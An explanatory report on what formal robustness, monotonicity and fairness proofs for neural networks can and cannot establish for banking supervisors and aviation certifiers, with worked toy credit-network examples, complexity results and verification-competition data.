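# What formal guarantees of neural network robustness can and cannot offer regulators in credit scoring and safety-critical control

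## What a robustness proof says and what a regulator must decide

A robustness proof shows mathematically that a neural network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, whereas testing covers only those that somebody tried, so a proof appeals to anyone who has to vouch for a network before it can do harm. Engineers have long used such proofs on conventional software and hardware, and researchers have adapted the techniques to neural networks over roughly the past decade.

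Robustness guarantees matter in practice to two kinds of official decision. The first is a banking supervisor's judgement of a lender that scores loan applicants with a neural network. In the United States, the bank validates the model and the supervisor judges how well the bank manages the risk, but the supervisor does not approve the model itself. The current text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Fed and two other banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary scoring networks but excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. A bank that follows it examines whether the model's design makes sense, compares the model's outputs with what later happened, and monitors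 whether performance holds up as products, clients and markets change.

The other decision is whether to certify an aircraft that uses a learned controller, a network that turns sensor readings into commands. An authority must decide whether the evidence is good enough before the aircraft enters service. In Europe that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggested that an authority might want to know what the system is for, what nobody should use it for, and where the boundaries of its operational domain are. The authority might also want to know whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, how that evidence connects with the safety assessment, and how the operator will notice drift after deployment. The agency also lists robustness as one of several properties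 that the developer has to verify.

The supervisor judges a bank's practice and the authority judges an aircraft, and for both, a proof about a network is one piece of evidence among many.

### The network as a function

For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a function that takes one list of numbers and returns another. It computes the output through several layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. In most verification work that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Once training has fixed the weights, anyone who has them can compute the output for any single input, but it is much harder to establish something about all the inputs at once.

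The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Take one input x, write D(x) for the decision the network's output leads to, and choose a distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, D(x') = D(x).

The double bars denote distance, measured here as the largest change in any single input. With ε = 0.05, every input can move up or down by as much as 0.05 at the same time, so the allowed combinations of inputs form a box around x. The set of combinations that a proof covers is its verified region.

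*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) states the condition with the correct label in place of D(x). This is a stronger requirement, because the network must also be right at x. Someone can supply the correct label for a picture of a traffic sign, but not for a loan application, because on the day of the decision nobody knows whether the applicant will repay. A lender can therefore usually use only the weaker condition, which a network can satisfy by giving the same wrong answer at x and at every nearby input.

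A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds throughout the region. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input inside the region that breaks the property. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its method was too coarse to prove or refute the property. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the international standard on the subject, calls this outcome "inconclusive".

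An outsider can check a refutation in seconds by running the network on the counterexample. A "proved" verdict is harder to check, and in most cases the outsider has to trust the verifier. The yearly contest between verifiers has rules that reflect this difference, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A correct proof or refutation earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

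A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls these the most important traits for classifying verification methods from a safety perspective. A regulator should care far more about soundness, because an incomplete verifier wastes effort when it fails to prove a true property, while an unsound one can give a false assurance that the regulator cannot distinguish from a valid one.

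### A credit network with two inputs

A network small enough to work by hand can produce all three answers. Let x₁ be an applicant's debt ratio and x₂ the length of employment, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes a score

s = 1 − ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁),

and the lender approves the loan if s is at least 0.9. Consider an applicant at (0.4, 0.6). Then 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.2, and the score is 1 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2, a comfortable approval. The lender would like to know whether small errors in the application form could have cost this person the loan.

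The least computationally demanding way to look for a proof is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with the range in which it can lie and carries the ranges through the formula. Suppose both inputs may be off by up to 0.05. The debt ratio then lies between 0.35 and 0.45 and the employment length between 0.55 and 0.65, so 2x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.05 and 0.35. The lowest score these ranges allow is 1 − 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.0. This is above 0.9, so the verifier has proved that every applicant in the box is approved.

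If the error widens to 0.1, the range of 2x₁ − x₂ becomes −0.1 to 0.5, which ReLU trims to 0 to 0.5, and x₁ can be as low as 0.3. The bound falls to 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is below the approval threshold, so the answer is "unknown". But the calculation used a debt ratio of 0.5 in one term and 0.3 in the other, and no applicant in the box scores 0.8. The true minimum is 1.0, at the corner (0.5, 0.5), so a complete verifier proves that every applicant in the box is approved.

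The property is false at 0.2. The box now includes the point (0.6, 0.4), where 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.8 and the score is 1 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.8. The lender would refuse this applicant, so the point is a counterexample.

| Error allowed in each input | Interval bound on lowest score | True lowest score | Interval arithmetic alone | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.1 | proved | proved |
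| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | unknown | proved |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | unknown | refuted |

For this applicant the true minimum is 1.2 − 2ε, which reaches 0.9 at ε = 0.15. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call such a limit the maximal safe radius. The interval bound drops twice as fast, as 1.2 − 4ε, and reaches 0.9 at ε = 0.075. Between 0.075 and 0.15 the approval is robust, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it. An "unknown" on a verification report therefore means only that the method could not determine whether the approval is robust.

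### How verifiers reach their answers

The engineer writes the exact network and the negation of the desired property (here, s < 0.9) as a set of constraints, then has a general-purpose solver look for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. The solver can be a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver or a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver. In the MILP version, each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative gets an on/off switch. The toy network at 0.1 needs one, for ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). With the switch on, the score is 1 − x₁ + x₂, which never falls below 1.0 in the box. With it off, the score is 1 + x₁, which never falls below 1.3. Neither case allows a score under 0.9, so approval is certain. The method is sound and complete on paper, but each switch doubles the number of cases, so thirty switches make about a billion, and in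 the worst case the running time grows exponentially.

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It carries guaranteed upper and lower limits from the inputs to the output. Its crudest form is interval arithmetic, and better versions use straight-line bounds that track which input each quantity depends on. When z runs from −0.1 to 0.5, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (5/6)(z + 0.1). Substituting that line into the toy formula shows that the score is at least 0.917 − 0.667x₁ + 0.833x₂. This bound has its minimum in the box at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals 1.0, so the tighter bounds prove approval at 0.1 without splitting any cases. On larger networks the slack accumulates with each layer, and bound propagation by itself is sound but incomplete. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem in two, either by dividing the box or by fixing one ReLU as on or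 off, then bounds each half and keeps splitting wherever the bounds are still too loose. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines straight-line bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound, and for smaller networks it also calls a MILP solver.

Reachability analysis computes a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. In increasing order of precision, the sets may be boxes, zonotopes (symmetric, flat-sided shapes that can tilt to record how quantities vary together), or general polytopes. If the whole set lies within the permitted limits, the property holds. The approach is especially useful for controllers. An analyst can feed the set of possible commands into the machine's equations, obtain a set of possible next positions and speeds, feed that set back into the network, and repeat for as many time steps as needed.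 Each round adds some overestimation, so after many steps the set may be too large to be useful. The analysis can also run backwards, from an output to all the inputs that lead to it. For most real networks the exact backward answer is too long to print, but for the toy network it is short: over the whole range of inputs, the lender approves precisely when x₁ is at most x₂ + 0.1.

In randomised smoothing, the operator runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the majority decision. A theorem converts the size of the majority into a distance within which no change to the input can overturn that decision. If the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both inputs of the toy applicant, the network approves about 98.3% of the noisy copies. The distance is then 0.1 × 2.12, or about 0.21, measured in a straight line across the two inputs.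 In practice the operator has to estimate the 98.3% by sampling, so the guarantee has a small stated chance of being wrong. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, separates worst-case guarantees from probabilistic ones on similar grounds, with sampling as a way to check the probabilistic kind. Smoothing is attractive for large networks because it needs no access to their internal workings. But its guarantee covers only the majority decision, so a lender that certifies that decision and then deploys the plain network has no guarantee about the network it deployed.

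### From a proof to a claim

Each of these methods produces a statement about a function, but a firm has to defend an assurance claim, a statement about a system's fitness that it must support with argument and evidence. Examples are "clerical errors do not change our lending decisions" and "this aircraft keeps its distance from other traffic". The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes an assurance case as a reasoned, auditable document that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. The current international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* (2025), uses the same parts. The second part of the ISO/IEC/IEEE series also treats scope and assumptions separately, as the context that bounds a claim, and a verified region would naturally go there. *A Structured Approach to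 Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods as evidence alongside behavioural tests and comparisons with other systems.

A proof supports an assurance claim only if it meets five requirements: it must prove the right property, over the right region, for the right artefact, in the right system, and under conditions that last. The evidence that follows, from complexity theory to the wording of the rules, bears on these requirements. If one of them fails, the claim loses its support, but the failure is easy to miss because the theorem is still true.

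A robustness proof supports a claim only if it proves the property that the claim depends on. The toy network has a flaw that no robustness proof around the applicant at (0.4, 0.6) will reveal. With employment length held at 0.6, raising the debt ratio from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the score from 1.1 to 1.3. Approvals are unaffected because both scores are far above 0.9, but a lender that also set interest rates from the score would charge the less indebted person more. To rule that out, the lender needs a separate proof of monotonicity, meaning that the output moves only in the required direction when one input rises. Proving fair treatment across protected groups would require another theorem.

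The proof at 0.05 covers only one applicant and the box around that applicant. Another applicant at (0.6, 0.55) scores 0.95 and gets the loan, but an error of 0.05 in each input can move that person to (0.65, 0.5), where the score is 0.85 and the loan is refused. Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model* that such guarantees hold only for small regions around individual points. They describe a way to get larger regions by clustering similar data points that share a label and verifying outwards from the centre of each cluster. A global property must hold over the whole input domain, so it avoids this limitation if a verifier can prove it.

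The size of the box also matters, but it is hard to judge until someone converts it into ordinary units. If the employment scale runs to twenty years, 0.05 is one year, so the proof does not cover a payroll record that is wrong by eighteen months. For a controller, the relevant comparison is with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer declares the system fit to operate. A proof about slightly noisy sensor readings in clear weather does not cover most of that domain.

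The artefact is the system that actually runs. Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. At an error of exactly 0.15, the toy applicant's worst-case score is exactly 0.9, which is an approval in real arithmetic, but a rounding error in the last digit could make it a refusal. The organisers of the verification contest had the same problem deciding which counterexamples were genuine. They fixed one version of the software that runs the networks so that borderline cases would come out the same way each time, but Ladner and colleagues concede that this still does not define validity independently of the implementation. Rounding is also the mildest discrepancy. The deployed network may have been compressed or converted since the proof, and the proof normally does not cover the code that turns "twelve years" into 0.6.

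A proof about the network alone covers part of the system and establishes an open-loop property, which concerns only the output for a given input. Whether an aircraft keeps its distance from others is a closed-loop property, which depends on how the network, the aircraft and the surrounding traffic interact over time. A controller can give a defensible command at every instant and still bring the aircraft too close to another over thirty seconds. The network is also just one part of the system in lending, where a score passes through affordability rules, data from credit bureaus and sometimes a loan officer before it becomes a decision. The Federal Reserve guidance warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

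Finally, the conditions have to keep holding while the network is in use. A theorem about fixed weights stays true, but it stops being useful once the network is retrained. Even without retraining, distribution shift, a change between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use, can carry inputs out of the verified region. A runtime monitor, which checks inputs or states during operation and triggers a fallback when they leave permitted limits, may help here. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using verified regions as guards in this way. But a monitor on the inputs cannot detect a recession that leaves an applicant's inputs unchanged at (0.4, 0.6) and makes similar people much less likely to repay. The approval would be as robust as before, and the bank would discover the mistake only as the loans went bad.

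## What theory says about the cost and reach of proofs

The toy credit network has two ReLUs and two inputs, so a person can check every case by hand. A bank's scoring network may have hundreds of ReLUs and twenty or more inputs, and a vehicle's vision network has far more of both. Some limits on verification follow from mathematics alone, so they apply equally to lenders and aircraft makers.

### Why proofs are expensive

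*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, in this case by running the network on the proposed counterexample. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. A verifier that settled every ReLU network in time polynomial in its size would therefore make all of those problems quick to solve, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

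The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues write true as 1 and false as 0 and compute each clause as

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three q's are 0, y is 0, and if at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The network adds up the y values for all the clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses only when the assignment solves the puzzle. A method that could always decide whether the output can reach that number could solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

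A network's inputs can lie between 0 and 1, and the extra ReLUs in Katz and colleagues' published construction, which are meant to exclude such values, do not exclude 0.5. The theorem still holds because other constructions avoid the problem. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, counts both a variable and its negation as zero at 0.5, so every satisfied clause stays satisfied when the inputs are rounded to 0 or 1.

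The difficulty arises because each ReLU can double the number of cases. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), from the same team, gives a worst-case count of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, linear problems for each of the team's collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. The team's solver still proved properties of those networks because it derives bounds showing that many ReLUs are always on or always off, so it doesn't have to split them into cases. For example, the toy network's first ReLU is always on in the box of half-width 0.05.

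NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, so a particular network may be easier to verify. The difficulty can even depend on how the function is written. One benchmark in the 2026 verification contest rewrites existing networks so that they compute exactly the same function but contain more ReLUs whose active or inactive state a verifier cannot determine in advance. Adding a little noise to the weights would not remove the hard cases either. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time even when random noise is added to every weight.

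Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is co-NP-complete. No known form of evidence for co-NP-complete problems is always both short and quick to check, which is why a "proved" verdict is harder to check than a counterexample.

### Monotonicity and harder questions

Checking monotonicity means comparing two runs of the network, one on an applicant and one on the same applicant with, say, more debt. A verifier can do this by analyzing two copies of the network together and requiring their inputs to be equal except for debt. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, like robustness certification. It is also co-NP-complete to check counterfactual fairness, which here means that the decision stays the same when only a protected characteristic changes.

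Checking whether a network is monotonic in one of its inputs is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. Suppose a network g has an output above zero for some input exactly when a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. Add an input t between 0 and 1, and let the new network output ReLU(g − t). If the puzzle has no solution, the output is zero for every t. If it has one, raising t lowers the output at some inputs. Deciding whether the output ever falls as t rises therefore decides whether the puzzle has a solution.

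Wurm acknowledges that researchers already knew the ReLU result from work on rules extracted from networks. Checking monotonicity is in the same complexity class as certifying robustness, so a lender can use the same solvers, but it tends to take more computation. The check uses two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and a monotonicity requirement usually covers the whole domain, where fewer ReLUs are always on or always off. Over the whole toy domain, 2x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 2, so a verifier can no longer treat the first ReLU as always on. A lender can avoid the search by choosing an architecture that is monotone by construction, which Wurm considers a reasonable response.

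Sigmoidal networks are harder to verify than ReLU networks. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so once a verifier has guessed which ReLUs are on, it only has to solve a linear program. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has no linear pieces. Wurm finds that for networks with the usual sigmoidal functions, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness are ∀ℝ-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. Wurm takes this as the reason existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear models or are incomplete. Many scoring networks use a sigmoid only at the end, to turn a score into a probability. This final sigmoid doesn't make verification harder, because a verifier can compare the score before the sigmoid with the equivalent threshold.

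Other questions are harder even for ReLU networks. A firm that buys a model might want to know whether it contains a backdoor, a fixed pattern that forces one outcome whatever the other inputs are. Wurm proves that, for patterns drawn from a finite set of values, detecting one is a level above robustness certification in the polynomial hierarchy. No polynomial number of robustness checks can therefore settle the question in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. A manufacturer might worry that memory faults will alter the weights. Verification must then handle products of unknown weights and unknown signals, and it is thought to be harder than any problem in NP, even for a network with no nonlinear functions.

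### What verifiers handle now

Worst-case theory predicts little about ordinary networks, so contest results are a better guide to how large a network verifiers can handle. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 of them and refuted it in 1,182. A bank or manufacturer should not expect the same rate, because participants vote on which benchmarks count and almost a third of the problems come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). Some proposers, however, made their benchmarks harder by removing the easy problems. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

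| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generated camera images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small images, fully connected networks | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
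| Small images in 100 classes, convolutional networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers could handle nearly all networks with up to 68 million parameters when only five inputs could vary, but they left many problems unsettled on much smaller networks with thousands of inputs. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, but some of the properties checked on it let only one pixel change. The vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

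*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier designed to cover many kinds of network. It handles feedforward, convolutional, recurrent and graph networks as well as video classifiers, but not yet attention. The team describes its tests as feasibility demonstrations. On a classifier of four-frame video clips, the tool proved 7 of 10 cases and returned "unknown" for the rest. It can also account for errors in a network's weights. When the weights in one layer of a digit classifier could be off by up to 0.2% of their range, it proved the result for 69 of 100 images.

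For networks too large for exact analysis, the same tool has a probabilistic mode based on sampling. On a small object detector, it gave 99.9% confidence that a new input from the sampled distribution has a 99.9% probability of producing an output inside the computed set. The software reports this result in the same form as a proof, even though the set may omit the outputs of some inputs, so anyone who receives a result needs to ask which mode produced it.

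### How much of the domain a proof covers

Suppose a scoring network has 20 features, each scaled from 0 to 1. A box of half-width 0.05 is 0.1 wide in every feature, so it fills 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ of the domain. A million non-overlapping boxes of this size fill 10⁻¹⁴ of it, or one part in a hundred trillion.

These fractions measure volume, though, and applicants are not spread evenly over the domain. In an extreme case, all 20 features rise and fall together, so every applicant lies on the diagonal from all zeros to all ones. Ten boxes placed corner to corner along the diagonal then cover every applicant but fill only 10⁻¹⁹ of the domain. Volume can also overstate how many applicants a proof covers. If one feature is the number of missed payments, a proof for every combination in which that feature exceeds 0.05 covers 95% of the volume but excludes every applicant with no missed payments, who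 may be the majority.

The lender should care about the probability that the next applicant falls in the verified region, and it can estimate this from a sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen recent applications all fall inside, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications from the same population fall outside. Unlike the proof about the region itself, this estimate is statistical, and it no longer holds when the mix of applicants changes.

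Another option is to run the verifier on each applicant on the day of the decision, so that the box is always centred on that applicant. A supervisor who reviews the model beforehand then gets a procedure instead of a finished proof, and running it can be slow. Tumlin and colleagues tried per-person fairness checks on census records with two small networks. When only the sensitive attribute could change, the tool certified 89% of people for one network and 87% for the other, in under 0.8 seconds per person. When the other features could also vary by 0.1, the shares fell to 22% and 27%, and the second network, which has only 50 hidden neurons, needed 99 seconds per person.

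A controller with five inputs is much easier to cover. Boxes 0.1 wide divide a five-input domain into 100,000 pieces, which a verifier can check in about 28 hours at one second each. With twenty inputs there are 10²⁰ pieces, and checking them would take about three trillion years. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer pieces than a uniform grid. Researchers often return to the networks for aircraft collision avoidance partly because they have only five inputs. The control benchmark in the table requires its safety properties to hold at every state in a bounded space, and three tools settled all 12 of its problems.

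A network that reads camera images loses the advantage of a small input domain, because every pixel is an input. One contest benchmark, meant for indoor robots, tests whether a classifier's output stays the same while the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Engineers can sometimes restore a small domain by putting an image generator in front of the network. In the benchmark with the vehicle ahead, one generator input sets the vehicle's distance and four more vary the surroundings. The proof then covers only images the generator can produce, so somebody still has to argue that these resemble the real camera's images.

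### Global properties and the decision boundary

If small boxes cover too little, the alternative is to prove a property over the whole domain at once. Monotonicity suits this approach because a lender wants it to hold for every applicant. Tool support is recent. The contest's older standard format had no direct way to express properties that, like monotonicity, apply one network twice, but the version that appeared in 2026 does.

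Robustness in its simple form, however, cannot hold globally. If a network approves an applicant at one point and refuses an applicant at another, we can divide the straight line between them into steps shorter than ε. The decision must change across at least one step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample because they are less than ε apart but get different decisions. The argument applies to any classifier, however good, that gives more than one answer on a domain without gaps. In the toy network, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.50 and employment of 0.40 scores exactly 0.9 and gets the loan. If the debt ratio rises to 0.51, the score falls to 0.89 and the lender refuses.

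A usable global property has to allow for this boundary, for example by limiting how fast the score can change. In the toy network, moving each input by at most ε moves the score by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.05 the score moves by at most 0.1, so a single proof guarantees that everyone who scores at least 1.0 stays approved and everyone who scores below 0.8 stays refused. Wurm points out that individual fairness, in the version that requires similar treatment for similar people, is a condition of this type.

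The applicants in between, with scores from 0.8 up to 1.0, occupy 18% of the toy domain. Except for a few at the domain's edges, an error of 0.05 in each input can reverse their decisions, so a better verifier would not help them. Any lender with a cut-off has such applicants. The lender can ask them for better documents or send them to a loan officer, but it cannot truthfully claim that small errors never change its decisions.

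### Robust and wrong

A network can be proved robust at every input and still be useless to a lender. For example, a classifier that approves everybody is robust at every input for every ε. It is also monotone and treats all protected groups alike, so it would pass every robustness, monotonicity and fairness check discussed so far.

The toy network's score can rise with debt even inside the box where the approval is proved robust, which extends 0.1 from (0.4, 0.6) in each coordinate. With an employment figure of 0.70, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.30 scores 1.30, while one with a debt ratio of 0.35 scores 1.35. The score rises with debt wherever the debt ratio is less than half the employment figure, which is a quarter of the domain. The global limit on how fast the score changes does not rule this out, because it limits the size of a change but not its direction. A rule that approves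 everyone with a debt ratio below 0.5 is monotone, but its decision still flips at 0.5, so proving either robustness or monotonicity does not establish the other.

### When robustness costs accuracy

Whether a robust classifier has to be less accurate depends on how far apart the classes are in a given domain. If every input of one class is more than 2ε from every input of the other, a rule that assigns each input to the nearer class is always right. It is also robust, because an input changed by up to ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from the other. Robustness therefore need not reduce accuracy in principle, although a training method still has to find such a rule. Traffic signs plausibly meet the condition for small pixel changes, since slightly changing the shade of a stop sign does not turn it into a speed limit sign.

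Robustness and accuracy conflict when the most informative feature is also fragile. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Feature a is either 0 or 1 and predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, for repayers and defaulters alike. Feature b is 0.52 for everyone who repays and 0.48 for everyone who defaults. A rule based on b is always right on clean data, but an error of 0.05 can flip its decision for any applicant. A rule that is robust within 0.05 at every applicant must treat two people with the same a alike, because their values of b differ by at most 0.04. It can therefore use only a, which limits its accuracy to 80%. If the required ε is below 0.02, a rule based on b can be both robust and always right.

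Whether the lender should accept a loss of 20 percentage points in accuracy depends on how large the errors in its data are. If entries for b are off by up to 0.05, the model with perfect accuracy on clean data would not be perfect in use anyway. If they are accurate to within 0.01, the lender would be giving up accuracy to guard against errors that do not occur.

In lending the classes overlap, since two people with identical applications can turn out differently. No rule is always right, but a lender may still be able to choose a robust rule without losing accuracy. Suppose debt ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the chance of default equals the debt ratio. The most accurate rule refuses everyone above 0.5 and is right 75% of the time. About 70% of its decisions are right and would also stay the same if the debt ratio were off by 0.05. No other cut-off does better on either measure,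 so in this example the most robust cut-off is also the most accurate.

For image classifiers, Ladner and colleagues report measured results from networks trained specifically to make their robustness provable. One design had 83.5% accuracy on a ten-class image set, and the verifier certified 66.0% of the images as both correctly classified and robust when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the same design had 57.2% accuracy, and the verifier certified 35.5% of the images. All these networks come from one training method, so other robust classifiers would not necessarily lose as much accuracy or certified robustness.

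The certified figures also depend on the verifier. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified figure was lower, at 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If the networks were robust on all the images that timed out, the wider one would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. A regulator who compared only the certified figures would prefer the narrower network, although the wider one may be more robust.

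## Verification experiments on credit models

Most published verification experiments on credit data study small neural networks, but many lenders use other models. Logistic-regression scorecards remain common in consumer lending, and lenders that have moved to machine learning often choose gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A supervisor who receives a proof about a neural network should therefore check that the lender actually uses a neural network. A lender can prove the same kinds of properties for scorecards and trees, sometimes with much less computation.

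### Scorecards and trees

A scorecard adds up weighted inputs: s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If every input may be off by up to ε, the lowest possible score is s − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so checking local robustness for any applicant takes one line of arithmetic. The score never rises with debt if the weight on debt is zero or negative, and it does not depend on gender if the weight on gender is zero. Many scorecards first sort each input into bands, so the lender compares the points for neighbouring bands instead.

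A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests and ends at a leaf, which holds a fixed number. Each leaf covers a box in the input domain. To verify one tree, a program lists the leaves whose boxes overlap the applicant's box and takes the lowest number among them.

Several trees are harder to verify than one, because the same applicant must be able to reach all the chosen leaves. Suppose one tree adds 0.7 to the score when the debt ratio is below 0.45 and 0.4 otherwise, while a second adds 0.3 below 0.42 and 0.6 otherwise. The applicant's debt ratio is 0.44 and may be off by 0.05. Adding the lowest leaf of each tree gives 0.7, which is under a cut-off of 0.9. But no applicant can reach both leaves, since the first requires a debt ratio of at least 0.45 and the second requires one below 0.42. The lowest possible score is 1.0, so the approval is robust. An exact verifier searches for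 the lowest-scoring combination of compatible leaves, for instance with a MILP solver. Bounding each tree separately is faster but incomplete, like interval arithmetic on a network.

In the worst case this search is as hard as verifying a ReLU network. In practice, any tree with no threshold inside the applicant's box adds a constant and can be left out of the search. Unlike the toy network, trees offer no provable limit on how fast the score changes, because the score jumps at a threshold however small the change in the input. The only provable limit is on how far the score can jump within a given distance. Popular boosting packages can, however, impose monotonicity during training.

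### Flipping the recorded gender

*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested nine networks with between 11 and 202 neurons, three on each of three public data sets. German Credit holds records of 1,000 borrowers, each labelled a good or bad risk. Adult Census is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and Bank Marketing to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit.

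For each network, the team drew 100 records at random and changed the recorded gender, or the age for Bank Marketing. The tool computed the exact set of outputs the network could produce and checked whether the predicted label stayed the same. The network's verified fairness score is the share of records whose label did not change. The German Credit networks, with 52, 102 and 11 neurons, scored 74%, 77% and 74% respectively.

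Checking all 100 records took less than a second per network. This test hardly needs a verifier, because when gender has two recorded values and nothing else changes, running the network twice gives the same answer. Reachability analysis becomes useful in the team's second test, where the numerical features may also vary by between 0.02 and 0.1, so that each record stands for infinitely many similar people. The scores fell as the permitted variation grew, less steeply for German Credit than for Adult Census. Some runs took several minutes, and anything unfinished after 600 seconds was marked "unknown" and counted against the score.

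Each pass is a proof about one record, but the pass rate is an estimate from a sample. If 74 of 100 randomly drawn records pass, the 95% confidence interval for the whole population runs from about 65% to 82%. If 77 pass, it runs from about 68% to 84%. These figures therefore aren't enough to rank the three German Credit networks.

The scores may also measure something other than fairness. Tumlin and colleagues define a pass as an unchanged label, whether or not the label was right. Yet the share of records that failed is close to each network's ordinary error rate and far above what Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) found on the same data in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. They took networks from earlier fairness studies, including the study that supplied the *FairNNV* designs, and counted how many records in each full data set changed decision when only the protected attribute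 changed.

| Data set and attribute | Records not certified by Tumlin and colleagues | Error rate of those networks | Records that changed decision in the count by Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, gender | 23–26% | 24–26% | 2.6% |
| Adult Census, gender | 11–13% | about 15% | 2.7% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 11–16% | about 11% | 1.1% |

If the true rate for German Credit were 2.6%, a sample of 100 would almost never contain 23 failures. Either the two teams' networks differ a great deal, which is possible because Tumlin's team trained its own, or the scoring counts a misclassified record as a failure, as robustness tests on images usually do. In the second case, a score of 74% mostly measures accuracy, and recorded gender decides the outcome for far fewer borrowers than a reader would infer from the score. Anyone relying on such a score should check in the code which label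 the tool compares against. They should also check this for the 89% and 87% that the team's later tool, NNV3, reported for census records, since two of the census networks here have exactly those scores.

### Proxies

*FairNNV* calls the first test counterfactual fairness, a term that Kusner and colleagues introduced with a causal meaning. In their definition, the counterfactual changes the applicant's group and everything that depends on it. For example, a woman who took parental leave might have had a longer employment record as a man, so the causal comparison changes her employment record along with her gender. The verified test changes only the group feature and holds the others fixed. To prove the causal version, a lender would first need a causal model of how gender affects the other features, and the proof would depend on that model's accuracy.

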